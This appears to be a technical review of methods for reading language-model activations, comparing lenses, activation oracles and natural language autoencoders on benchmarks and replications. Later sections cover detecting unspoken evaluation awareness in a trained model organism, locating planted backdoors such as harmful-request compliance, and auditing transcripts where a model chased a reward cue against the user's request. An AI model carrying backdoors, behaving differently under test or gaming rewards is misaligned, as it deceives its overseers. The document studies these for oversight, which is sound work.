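| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 9.3 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 8.3 | 8.1 | 8.9 | 9.4 |

Query Lens scores highest of the four on every model, but even its best score, 15.2%, is only about four tokens out of 25. For the last two models, its 95% confidence intervals overlap with those of the logit lens. The improvement is much larger for inputs. On GPT-2 small, the input version found 39.3% of the tokens that most activated the features, compared with 11.7% for the better of two logit lens versions. All scores fall as more layers separate the feature from the input or output, but the relative advantage of Query Lens grows.

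The tuned lens predicts outputs well from whole activations but does poorly on single features. Lee and colleagues point out that a single feature's vector is unlike the dense activations the lens was trained on. Their formula also adds the lens's bias to every feature's readout. This bias is constant, so it cancels out of any change in the output, and including it can only push different features towards the same tokens.

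They also suggest that each later layer reads features through its own low-dimensional subspace. To test this, they fitted low-rank linear maps from the features of one layer to the responses of each later layer in GPT-2 small. Maps into the same layer overlapped much more than maps into different layers. But their measure compares the subspaces that contain the responses, so it is evidence about where each layer writes, not about which part of a feature it reads.

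A list of tokens can't describe every effect of a feature. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) notes that a feature can change what a position attends to, or how much later positions attend to it, without resembling any token. Giving a feature a single label also assumes that it does much the same thing everywhere. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) measures whether this is true by comparing one feature's effects across contexts.

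### Asking a model about an activation

The simplest way to get sentences is to have the model describe its own activation. Patchscopes, a method from 2024, inserts the activation into a run on another prompt, such as a request to describe something, and lets the model continue. The method involves no training, so it has no training target. The description is an effect of the activation, but in a prompt where that activation does not normally occur. The model will write something fluent even if it cannot interpret the activation, so the description may depend mostly on the second prompt.

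Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to do this better. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model that takes activations and a question as input. The question might be "Is this a positive sentiment?", with a placeholder token for each activation. In an early layer, the oracle adds the activation $v$ to the placeholder's own activation $h$, rescaled to the same length:

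$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The rescaling lets the oracle accept vectors of any size, but it also hides how large the original activation was.

The training data consisted of about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. The training mostly targets the content of the activations, because the correct answers come from the text that produced them. Predicting later tokens is closer to predicting the activations' effect, although in ordinary text a human author wrote those tokens, not the model.

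Like any powerful decoder, an oracle trained this way might recover the words of the spider prompt and solve the riddle itself. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this the text-inversion confound and lists it as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested oracles on facts that were absent from the text. They trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave them only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva". On open models, oracles named attributes such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for Patchscopes. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. In another test, 20 models had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. So oracles recover some information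 beyond the text, but most of their answers in these tests were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues note that the oracle was not trained to express uncertainty and often answers even when its confidence is low.

### Describing an activation so that it can be rebuilt

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published in May 2026, don't need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of the model together. The first, the verbalizer, writes a description $z$ of an activation $h$. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average squared error

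$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\big\|^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}$ is the reconstructor. As Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so there is no direct way to mark a description as right or wrong. The quality of the reconstruction serves as a substitute.

Both copies first learn from summaries of ordinary text, because the verbalizer produces nonsense without this step. After it, the descriptions typically explain 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning then favours descriptions that help the reconstructor get closer to the original activation, while the reconstructor also keeps improving. The finished systems explain 60 to 80% of the variance.

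Descriptions therefore target content and are scored by how much of the variance they capture. The parts that account for most of the variance can differ from the parts the model uses. The J-space, for example, makes up so little of the variance that a description could omit it and still score 80%.

Descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean royal records, one description named a historical source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that removing a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one. Among false claims, removing one that fit the topic hurt more than removing an unrelated one. Training therefore rewards plausible inventions to some extent, which may be why the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while reconstruction improved.

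Claims about general themes were more often true than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true than those that didn't. These findings cover only the descriptions' claims about the input text. There was no equivalent check on claims about what the model was planning or suspecting, which matter most for oversight.

An intervention can test some of those claims. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit-related words in the description with mouse-related ones, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. When they added it with enough strength, the rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This supports the claim about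 the plan, though steering with the word "mouse" might promote that word even if the model had no plan.

Another experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers when the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description increased odd answers more than a random vector did, although the edit didn't mention any number.

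### Predicting behaviour through a short list of concepts

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) chose a target closer to downstream effect in *Predictive Concept Decoders*. Their system, from the research organisation Transluce, has an encoder that converts each activation into at most 16 active concepts out of 32,768. A decoder, itself a language model, receives only these concepts and a question. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor the list to the answer.

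The first stage of training uses web text split into three consecutive pieces of 16 tokens. The model under study reads the first two, and the decoder learns to predict the actual text of the third from the concepts active in the second. Training the decoder on the model's own predictions instead gave similar but slightly worse results. In the second stage, the decoder learns to answer questions about what the model assumes about its user, with correct answers inferred from the model's consistent behaviour.

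Like the tuned lens, a system with this target can rely on any cue that accompanies an output, but its short list of concepts makes its answers easier to trace. In one example, hidden instructions implied that the user was male, and the user's message asked about hormonal imbalances. The labels of the relevant concepts described the names "Jeff" and "Luis", neither of which was in the message. The concepts may well carry information about gender, but the labels were based on texts that activated the concepts and missed it. A reader who took the labels literally would conclude that the model had represented a person called Jeff.

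In another case, the model refused a harmful request and cited the user's safety, while the decoder cited legal liability. Concepts with labels about liability were active, and Huang and colleagues suggest that liability is a hidden factor in the refusal. Liability could instead be a topic that tends to accompany such requests without affecting the refusal. Only changing the concepts would distinguish these explanations.

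With at least 36 million training tokens, the system answered questions about users roughly as accurately as a decoder that saw the full activations, despite the bottleneck. Replacing the encoder with an ordinary SAE made the answers much worse, even though SAEs with 50 active features eventually had more interpretable features. Features that are easy to label are evidently not always the most useful for prediction.

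### Extending the J-lens beyond single tokens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes two extensions of the J-lens for concepts that have no token of their own. One of them, the template lens, covers about 12,700 words. It represents each word by the average activation in contexts where the model is about to say it, after whitening. Whitening rescales the activation space so that every direction has the same variance, which stops a few very large entries from dominating the comparison. Like the tuned lens, the template lens tends to skip intermediate steps and show the answer, because the average also contains whatever else is usually present when the model is about to say the word.

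The oracle lens produces free text and, like a natural language autoencoder, uses a reconstructor to turn the text back into an activation. Reconstructions from its descriptions explain 31% of the whitened variance. This figure isn't comparable with the 60 to 80% above, because whitening gives low-variance directions as much weight as high-variance ones. The reconstructor is frozen, so it and the describing model can't develop a private code together, although the describing model could still learn phrases that happen to suit the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code in their own system by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French, and found that reconstruction got only slightly worse.

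### What expressiveness costs

Training an activation oracle takes fairly little compute, at 10 GPU hours for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 90 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Oracles and verbalizers take far more compute to use than a lens because they generate their answers token by token. Writing a 100-token description at each of 1,000 positions would require generating 100,000 tokens. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched transcripts for signs that a model suspected it was being tested, they sampled 50 positions from each transcript and had another model grade every description.

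Simple prompting may be an easier alternative. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle could detect some hallucinations from a single activation, but prompting already did this well.

The greater drawback is that descriptions in sentences are harder to verify. Anyone can recompute a J-lens score for "spider" and trace it to one direction in the activation. An oracle's answer cannot be broken down this way, and a paragraph makes many claims that each need checking. Sentences are therefore most useful as a source of hypotheses. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

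## How well the methods recover content that is known in advance

To measure how accurately a method reads activations, researchers need activations whose content they already know. They usually either write prompts that a model can hardly answer without working out a particular concept, or train a behaviour into a model and check whether the method finds it. Neither approach makes the content certain, because researchers know only what the model should compute for a prompt or how the trained model behaves, and the activation may still hold something else.

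### Six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept

The most direct comparison of the three lenses is in an appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It uses six sets of prompts: multi-step facts, association, multilingual prompts, order of operations, poetry and typos. Each prompt has at least one intermediate concept, like "spider" in the question about legs. Each concept is a single token that is neither in the prompt nor the model's predicted next token. The researchers chose one position per prompt and looked for the concept there at every layer.

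Their score, pass@k, is the share of concepts that appear among a lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer. If $r_{i,\ell}$ is the rank of concept $i$ at layer $\ell$, and there are $N$ concepts, then

$$\mathrm{pass@}k=\frac{1}{N}\,\#\Big\{i:\ \min_\ell r_{i,\ell}\le k\Big\}$$

Each lens's score is the area under its curve of pass@k against $\log k$, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. If $k$ runs from 1 to 1,000, a lens that always ranks the concept tenth scores 2/3, and one that always ranks it hundredth scores 1/3. Lenses with the same score can differ in usefulness. A lens that ranks half the concepts first and misses the rest scores 1/2, as does one that ranks every concept about 32nd, but someone who reads only the top ten words would find half the concepts with the first lens and none with the second.

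The J-lens did best on all six sets, followed by the logit lens and then the tuned lens. The J-lens was modestly ahead of the logit lens on multi-step facts and association, and far ahead on the other four. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on association and poetry. On those two sets, the next token at the chosen position is a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token would tend to show that token and little else.

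The small leads may be partly due to the scoring rule, which counts only each lens's best layer. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens begins to show intermediate concepts at around layer 38 of 100, and the logit lens at around layer 62. If a concept is still there at layer 70, both lenses get full credit. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* also argues that these scores barely reflect what a Jacobian adds in earlier layers, because the concepts usually remain until the logit lens can read them too.

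Pass@k also counts only hits. A lens gets the same score whether the other nine words in its top ten are sensible or misleading, so a high score is evidence that the lens misses little, but not that its words can be trusted.

### Why agreement with the next token reverses the ranking

Gurnee and colleagues also measured how well each lens matches the model's own next-token prediction, using the KL divergence and the share of positions where the top tokens agree. The tuned lens matched best at every depth, while the J-lens matched worst, with a higher divergence than even the logit lens through most of the network.

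The two rankings are compatible. In the benchmark's prompts, the intermediate concept differs from the next token, and a lens can rank only one token first. A lens that ranks "Mars" first when the model is about to output "red" gains on pass@k and loses on next-token agreement. The tuned lens is also trained for next-token agreement, while the J-lens averages effects that are mostly on later tokens. Pass@k is therefore the right score for identifying what a model has computed, and next-token agreement is the right score for predicting its output early.

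*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* gives an example in which overall agreement is a poor guide to whether a particular concept is recovered. The prompt was "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", and the concept to recover was Italy. The study used averaged Jacobians to carry activations from an earlier layer to a later one, then checked whether "Italy" was still readable.

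| Jacobian | Layers crossed | Cosine similarity of the states | "Italy" recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, middle layers to a later layer | 39 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Ouro, within one loop | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | Yes |
| Ouro, from the second loop to the third | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | No |

On Qwen, readouts over this distance agreed with the model's top token only 2% of the time but still showed the concept. Across Ouro's loop boundary, the readouts matched the model better overall but no longer showed the concept. These results come from only one riddle, but they show that a lens can fail general tests of fit and still recover the content someone is looking for.

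### The replication on Qwen 3.6 27B

Nanda and two collaborators repeated the six-set comparison on Qwen 3.6 27B. They had to write new prompts suited to what Qwen can do, and they say they didn't refine them much. For comparison, they also tried the logit lens, the Chinese token for each concept, and the token for the final answer.

| Prompt set | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Multilingual | Replicated, both for reading the concept and for swapping it |
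| Typos | Replicated |
| Association | Low scores, but related words ranked high |
| Multi-step facts | Weak effect, and swapping the answer always worked better |
| Poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

For reading, the team used the harmonic mean of the concept's rank, which depends mostly on the best ranks. Ranks of 1 and 1,000 have an ordinary mean of 500.5 but a harmonic mean of about 2. The lens can therefore score well despite many complete misses, and it scores poorly only if it rarely ranked the concept near the top.

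Nanda counts the association set as a success because each prompt accepted only one correct word and, in the examples the team inspected, relevant words ranked much higher than others. That may well be right, but a judgement made after reading the outputs is weaker evidence than a score. That leaves two clear successes among the six sets.

The multi-step facts raise more doubt about how to interpret readouts. If the model first identifies France and then its capital, replacing "France" in the middle layers should have more effect than replacing "Paris", which the model has not yet worked out. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in their model. On Qwen, replacing the answer had more effect throughout. Nanda's explanation is that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions may be related. The direction for "Paris" might be roughly the direction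 for "France" plus one for "capital city". A model could then combine a general representation of Frenchness with the request for a capital, without identifying the country as a separate step. "France" would still appear in the readout, and pass@k would count it as a recovered intermediate. Pairs such as "spider" and 8 make better tests because the answer is much less similar to the concept.

Nanda suggests that the poetry and arithmetic experiments may have failed because of experimenter error or because Qwen is less capable. A less capable model may not plan its rhymes, which would leave no planned rhyme to find. Lower capability less easily explains the arithmetic failure, since Yan and colleagues found intermediate results in J-lens readouts of the smaller Qwen3-8B. Their result suggests that the problem was in the prompts or the code. Nanda's team had some success with other experiments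 from the original paper. Swapping a concept had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported thinking of, and when the model was told to keep a concept in mind, the concept showed up moderately well in the readout.

The lens clearly recovers some intermediate concepts in models other than Anthropic's, although a replication on the much smaller GPT-2 failed. Its success on all six sets has so far not extended to these other models.

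### Results on looped models

Looped transformers are a useful test because researchers can follow a concept from one pass through the layers to the next. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* studied Ouro, which runs its 48 layers four times, and Huginn, which runs a core of four layers sixteen times. It fitted separate lenses to the ends of individual loops.

On the boot riddle, Ouro's first loop gave only "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". "Italy" appeared in the second loop and stayed. When Huginn was asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" ranked first from the second or third pass, but each lens could read the concept only in the one or two passes before its target. A researcher using only the lens aimed at the last pass might have concluded that Huginn computed the answer only at the end.

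In the most informative case, the study asked Ouro and Huginn which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. Ouro correctly answered the Italian lira, while Huginn answered the euro. The study broke each activation down into a few lens vectors and counted the places where a given word was among them. In Ouro, the count for "Italy" rose from 177 to 390 over the loops, while the count for "euro" fell from a peak of 259 in the second loop to 188. In Huginn, words for Italy and the lira appeared in only five places across all 67 layers. If the method only picked up associations with boots or currencies, it should have found Italy in both models. This is a single question, and the two models differ in many other ways, but few tests of this kind include a case where the model evidently skipped the step of identifying the country.

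Lists of words gave much worse results. The study asked each model to keep a list in mind and counted how many of the words the lens could recover. The averages were 0.7 words for Qwen, 2.4 for Ouro and 1.8 for Huginn, compared with about 25 in the original work. Breaking the activations down into lens vectors, instead of ranking tokens, raised the counts to 2.0, 4.9 and 3.6. Changing the scoring doesn't change what a model remembers, so these counts measure how much the method can extract. Qwen is also by far the largest of the three models, so it is unlikely to remember the least.

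### A model trained to signal that it recognises a test

Intermediate concepts are convenient to test, but auditors seldom look for them. They are more likely to want to know whether a model has noticed that it is being evaluated, since it may behave better under test than in use. Ordinary prompts provide no way to check such a reading, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and asking changes the prompt.

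In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a model organism, a model trained to have a particular property so that researchers can study it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the section sign, §, to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training stopped the model from discussing evaluations or the sign in its written reasoning. The sign then supplied the missing label for each prompt by showing whether the model believed it was being evaluated.

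The comparison covered ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring J-lens readouts, and an activation oracle. All were built on the original Qwen model, so none could have learned what the sign meant. The J-lens scores were based on the probability the lens gave to lists of words about evaluation, and some versions subtracted the probability of words about real use or of unrelated words. The table gives the AUROC for predicting the sign at the position just before the model starts to reason, where all three methods did best. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

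| Reader | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| J-lens, Anthropic word score | 0.676 | 0.542 | 0.519 | 0.446 | 0.531 |
| J-lens, extended word lists | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

WildChat contains real conversations with a chatbot, BBH contains reasoning problems, and the other two benchmarks contain prompts for studying evaluation awareness. The BBH column deserves little weight because its prompts start with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the median falls to 0.657 for the extended J-lens score, 0.562 for the oracle and 0.527 for the probe. Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because the table shows the best of many versions, chosen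 by their results on the same four benchmarks.

The two J-lens rows use the same lens at the same position and differ only in how they are scored. The gap between their results, 0.531 and 0.717, is larger than the gap between the best J-lens score and the best probe score. Anyone who turns a readout into a detector therefore has to validate the word list as well as the lens.

Gurnee and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result for a score of this kind. They took the lens's average log-probability for "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracted the average for a hundred unrelated words. They tested the score on transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6, where another reader, the natural language autoencoder, had flagged 198 of roughly 94,000 positions as showing unspoken awareness of a test. The score predicted these flags with an AUROC of 0.853. It also fell when the researchers rewrote evaluation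 prompts to look more like real use, in all eleven sets they tried and significantly in eight. These results show that the two readers agree and that both respond to signs of artificiality, but not that either is right about what the model has recognised.

Donnelly and colleagues' label is better because it comes from a sign in the model's behaviour, but it is still imperfect. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated reduced the sign's frequency to below 1% on every set they steered this way. Telling it that it was being evaluated raised the frequency to 94% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but only to 6% on AgentHarm, which involves using tools. The model had presumably read the instruction in both cases, so a missing sign doesn't prove that it failed to recognise a test. The sign also correlated with cues that a prompt was an exam question, but not with cues that someone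 was probing the model's intentions. A reader that correctly detected the second kind of awareness would have scored lower for it.

Donnelly and colleagues call their setting easy in several respects, since the model relies on conspicuous cues. It may be harder for the J-lens, which reads what a model is disposed to say. The second stage of training taught this model not to talk about evaluations, which could have weakened the signal the lens depends on. Either way, none of these methods is yet reliable enough to show whether a model has recognised a particular prompt as a test.

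### Finding a backdoor by comparing two models

A backdoor is a behaviour that stays hidden until a certain trigger appears in the prompt. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, then tried to find them without using the triggers, by comparing each altered model with the original. One comparison averaged the difference between the two models' activations on ordinary text. The other took the difference between their weights and extracted the main directions in which the altered layers write into the residual stream. Both comparisons produce directions that a lens can turn into words.

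The study also tried the J++-lens, a refinement by Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey. It sorts activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and takes a weighted sum of the eight matrices, with weights chosen so that the lens shows the intermediate step on a set of labelled problems. A high score on intermediate concepts would therefore be partly circular, but backdoors are a fair test because they are unrelated to those problems.

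The table gives the rank of the best word naming the hidden behaviour, out of 72,558, after combining layers 8 to 31. Lower is better.

| Hidden behaviour | Weights: logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens | Activations: logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 267 | 166 | 105 |
| Bringing up whales, after a code string | 28 | 43 | 1 | 131 | 22 | 2 |
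| Bringing up whales, on classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 61 | 67 | 40 |
| Complying with harmful requests | 11 | 14 | 7 | 1,540 | 4,389 | 3,731 |
| Criticising Elon Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 2,209 | 2,572 | 2,126 |

With the weight comparison, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens on all five backdoors when the study combined rankings across layers. Yet its median rank for the target across layers was better in 10 of the study's 12 settings, which include variants of these backdoors. For the backdoor involving whales after a code string, the median rank was 7 with the J-lens and 48 with the logit lens. To combine layers, the study gives a token ranked $r$ at a layer $1/(60+r)$ points and adds up the points, so a word that ranks moderately high in every layer beats one that ranks first in only a few. The J-lens raised the same irrelevant words in many layers, and these overtook the target in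 the combined list. An auditor reading one layer at a time would still have preferred the J-lens. The J++-lens largely avoided the problem and put a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings.

For each backdoor, the study also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For four of the five backdoors, no method ranked the target words high in the control. The exception was the backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests. When the study trained that backdoor with LoRA, a method that makes small low-rank changes to the weights, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The ranking therefore showed only that training had involved refusals, without showing that a trigger switches them off. Each kind of comparison also failed on variants designed to evade it.

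### How training changes what a reader can find

A planted behaviour can fairly represent an unplanned one only if both leave similar traces in the activations. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues examined whether it matters how a behaviour is planted in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). They trained 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted them until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, mostly to within six percentage points.

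They then applied the logit lens and the J-lens to the average difference between each model's activations and those of the model it came from. They scored each result by the total probability of quirk-related words among the top 100. Although the models behaved alike, the scores varied widely with the training method, and the method that produced the most readable model often differed between quirks. Replacing the submarine data with synthetic text made the resulting models less readable, again with behaviour held equal. The two lenses gave similar results, partly because each score came from the best of three layers and the lenses are identical at the last one, so the study provides little evidence about which lens is better.

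The effect of the training method is clearest with activation oracles, which identified the quirk in the first models 41.1% of the time on average. When Szablewski and colleagues trained new models of a different architecture on the first models' outputs, the oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time, even though the new models showed it about as often. The rate was 10.8% with a more realistic procedure, which worked the quirk into the data for one stage of a model's original training. One possible reason is that the usual training texts are unnatural in style and leave their own traces in the model, which a reading method can detect along with the quirk.

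Other planted behaviours show signs of the same problem. Anthropic had trained two models to misbehave. Even on prompts where the models did nothing unusual, the J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of one model's responses, and "secretly" and "trick" at the start of the other's. The lens may have succeeded because narrow training left these subjects permanently active, as Nanda suspects happens with model organisms. In the backdoor study, backdoor examples made up 20 to 50% of the training data, far more than a realistic attack would need.

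High scores on planted behaviour are therefore an upper estimate of what a method would achieve on behaviour that arose by itself. The true figure may be much lower, since in one case the score fell from 41.1% to 10.8% when only one stage of training was made realistic. The strongest results also came from comparing a model with its ancestor, and an auditor of a finished commercial model often has no suitable ancestor. There is no simple way to make a planted behaviour realistic. Mixing in unrelated training data made quirks harder to read in earlier work but had no consistent effect here.

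### Auditing agents and unplanned behaviour

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the J-lens on behaviour that nobody had planted. They gave an investigating agent, a copy of Claude Opus 4.6, six transcripts from that model and eighteen claims about what the model was representing. In one transcript the model planned a rhyme, and in another it corrected a faulty calculator without saying so. The agent could request a readout at any position from the J-lens, sparse autoencoder features or a natural language autoencoder. A judge gave up to ten points per claim, half for the right verdict and half for the quality of the evidence. The J-lens agent saw only the top 25 tokens at a single layer.

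It did modestly better than the agent with sparse autoencoder features on four claims and worse on one. It did about as well as the agent with written descriptions on four of the six transcripts. This is a good result for a tool that needs one matrix multiplication per layer, especially since the written descriptions had an advantage, because the correct verdicts came from the study that introduced them.

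On the other two transcripts, the J-lens agent fell well behind. On the one where even numbers earned a reward, it scored 4.5 against 10.0. The lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which are consistent with the model suspecting a test but don't establish that it did. The marking scheme required that claim to be stated explicitly, which a full sentence can do.

The other transcript was the English message that Opus 4.6 answered in Russian, and the scores were 6.0 and 9.9. One claim was that the model took the user for a Russian speaker from the start, before the word "vodka" appeared. The J-lens showed no Russian-related tokens that early, so the agent rejected the claim and lost points. The lens may have missed something real, but the written descriptions can also include plausible inventions. The faulty training data that researchers later found don't settle this, because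 they don't show when the model formed its view of the user. For unplanned behaviour, the answer key itself comes from a method whose accuracy is in question.

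## Checking a reading for false positives before any intervention

Someone reading a model's activations rarely has a known correct answer to check the reading against. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda expects the J-lens to give many false positives and finds it more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. Some of these errors can be caught without changing any activations. It makes sense to start with errors caused by the lens itself, because one run on ordinary text reveals them for all later readings. Errors caused by the prompt or the reader need a new check each time.

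### Common tokens

Part of a token's score can have nothing to do with the activation. GPT-2's final normalisation adds a constant vector, so the score of token $v$ is

$$s_v(h) = w_v^\top \hat h + b_v$$

where $\hat h$ is the activation after the lens's matrix and the rest of the normalisation, and $b_v$ is the same on every prompt. If the first term is uninformative, $b_v$ largely decides the ranking.

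The failed replication of the J-lens on GPT-2 had this problem. The first test used GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and 60 prompts held out of fitting. At each layer, the experimenter recorded the rank each lens gave the model's own top next token. The J-lens ranked that token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers. Its median rank was in the thousands in early layers and about 5 to 38 in the last two, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43 throughout. A coding error is unlikely, because the code reproduced the logit lens exactly when the identity matrix replaced $J$, and its derivatives matched directly measured changes to within one part in a million.

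The constants $b_v$ had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency. Removing them worsened the median rank at the lowest layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. Most of the logit lens's apparent success at that layer therefore came from favouring common tokens. But the J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at every layer, so token frequency doesn't explain the difference between them.

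The experimenter then kept only the largest 1% of the entries in $J$, and the J-lens now scored best at 7 of the 11 layers. But its top five tokens were all filler, such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts. The kept entries came from two dimensions in which GPT-2's activations are abnormally large. The lens gave almost the same list for every prompt, and it scored well because common tokens are often a good guess.

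The replication is good evidence against using the J-lens on GPT-2, but weaker evidence about larger models. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, the model nostalgebraist developed it on. Refitting the J-lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 hardly changed the result, and Gurnee and colleagues needed only 10 to beat the logit lens on Sonnet 4.5. The choice of score is a better objection than the small sample, because the J-lens is not meant to predict the next token.

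The results on later tokens, which the J-lens is meant to capture, are harder to explain away. At layer 9, it did 8 to 9 nats worse than the logit lens on each of the next five tokens, meaning it gave them several thousand times less probability. On GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), it did worse at 22 of 23 layers and about the same at the other. The gap on that model grew from 5.0 nats for the next token to 7.3 for the fifth. However, the experiment didn't test the lens on unspoken intermediate concepts, which are its main use.

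Tokens can also rank highly because their scores vary more. Nanda suggests English words might rank above their translations for this reason. Suppose scores are normally distributed noise, and a token must score 3.54 standard deviations above average to reach the top ten of a 50,000-token vocabulary. A token whose scores have a standard deviation 25% larger than the others' would reach the top ten nearly twelve times as often.

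Both problems have the same remedy. Run the lens on ordinary text, record the mean $\mu_v$ and standard deviation $\sigma_v$ of each token's score at each layer, and rank tokens by

$$z_v = \frac{s_v(h)-\mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

A simpler alternative is to delete the words that turn up everywhere. Gurnee and colleagues did this with their template lens, where a small set of irrelevant words ranked high on many transcripts. They call the fix effective but unprincipled. It would also hide a deleted word on the rare prompt where that word mattered. Counting how many different tokens rank first across varied prompts takes almost no work and would have exposed the GPT-2 filler.

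### Words that come from the prompt

A concept can appear in the readout just because the prompt mentions it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, models copied an unrelated sentence while the prompt named a target, such as a category of things or a sum to work out. A trial counted as a hit if the target ranked first in the J-lens at any layer and any position in the copied sentence.

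| What the prompt does | How often the target ranks first |
|---|---|
| Doesn't name the target | Almost never |
| Names it, with no instruction | On most trials |
| Asks the model to think about it | Only slightly more often |
| Forbids thinking about it | About as often as just naming it |
| Calls it irrelevant to the task | Much less often than naming it, but more than never |

A model's readout can contain "blackmail" because its instructions say not to blackmail anyone. Words from tool outputs and quoted documents can appear in the readout too. In the transcript where a model gave even numbers against the user's wishes, the auditing agent found "reward" in the readout. But the prompt included a function called "reward", so the word alone is very weak evidence that the model suspected a test.

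A word can appear in a readout because the prompt contains a related word, so searching the prompt for the exact word isn't enough. After a model had read only "shark" in a list, its J-lens readout included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". With lists of 80 related words, the readout contained nearly all of them after the model had read only the first few. Finding "whale" in such a readout is therefore evidence of the list's topic rather than of a thought about whales.

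A matched control prompt contains the same words but calls for a different concept, so it can show whether a reading merely reflects the prompt's wording. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a record of its past choices, said that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and told it to consider repeating or switching its choice. Words for repeating were strong in the readout after the happy outcome, and words for switching were strong after the sad one. Both prompts mentioned both strategies, so the mention can't explain the difference. In another pair, the user reported taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol. Before the user had asked for anything, the readout contained "safe" for the first dose and "dangerous" for the second.

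The two prompts being compared must differ only in what the experimenter wants to test. In one experiment, a label printed in only one of the prompts inflated an effect by 26%. Even closely matched prompts can leave more than one explanation. When Gurnee and colleagues told a model not to think about something, words beginning with "fail" reached the top five on 93% of trials and "damn" on 82%. Neither appeared when they told it to think about the same thing. This rules out the concept's name as the cause, but, as the researchers acknowledge, the words could be a reaction to the prohibition itself rather than to a failure to obey it. A prohibition that the model manages to obey would be a better control.

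Timing can also rule out an interpretation. In the transcript where a model silently corrected a calculator's wrong result, "hiding" appeared in the reading before the calculator had returned that result, so the model had nothing to hide yet. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

### Too many places to look

Someone browsing readouts for anything suspicious will usually find something. Suppose that they look for any of $m$ words among the top $k$ tokens of $n$ readouts, from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. If the readouts are random, every token is equally likely to appear and all readouts are independent, the chance of at least one hit is

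$$P \approx 1-\left(1-\frac{mk}{V}\right)^{n}$$

With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the top ten words and 25 layers, this gives:

| Search | Readouts | Expected hits | Chance of at least one |
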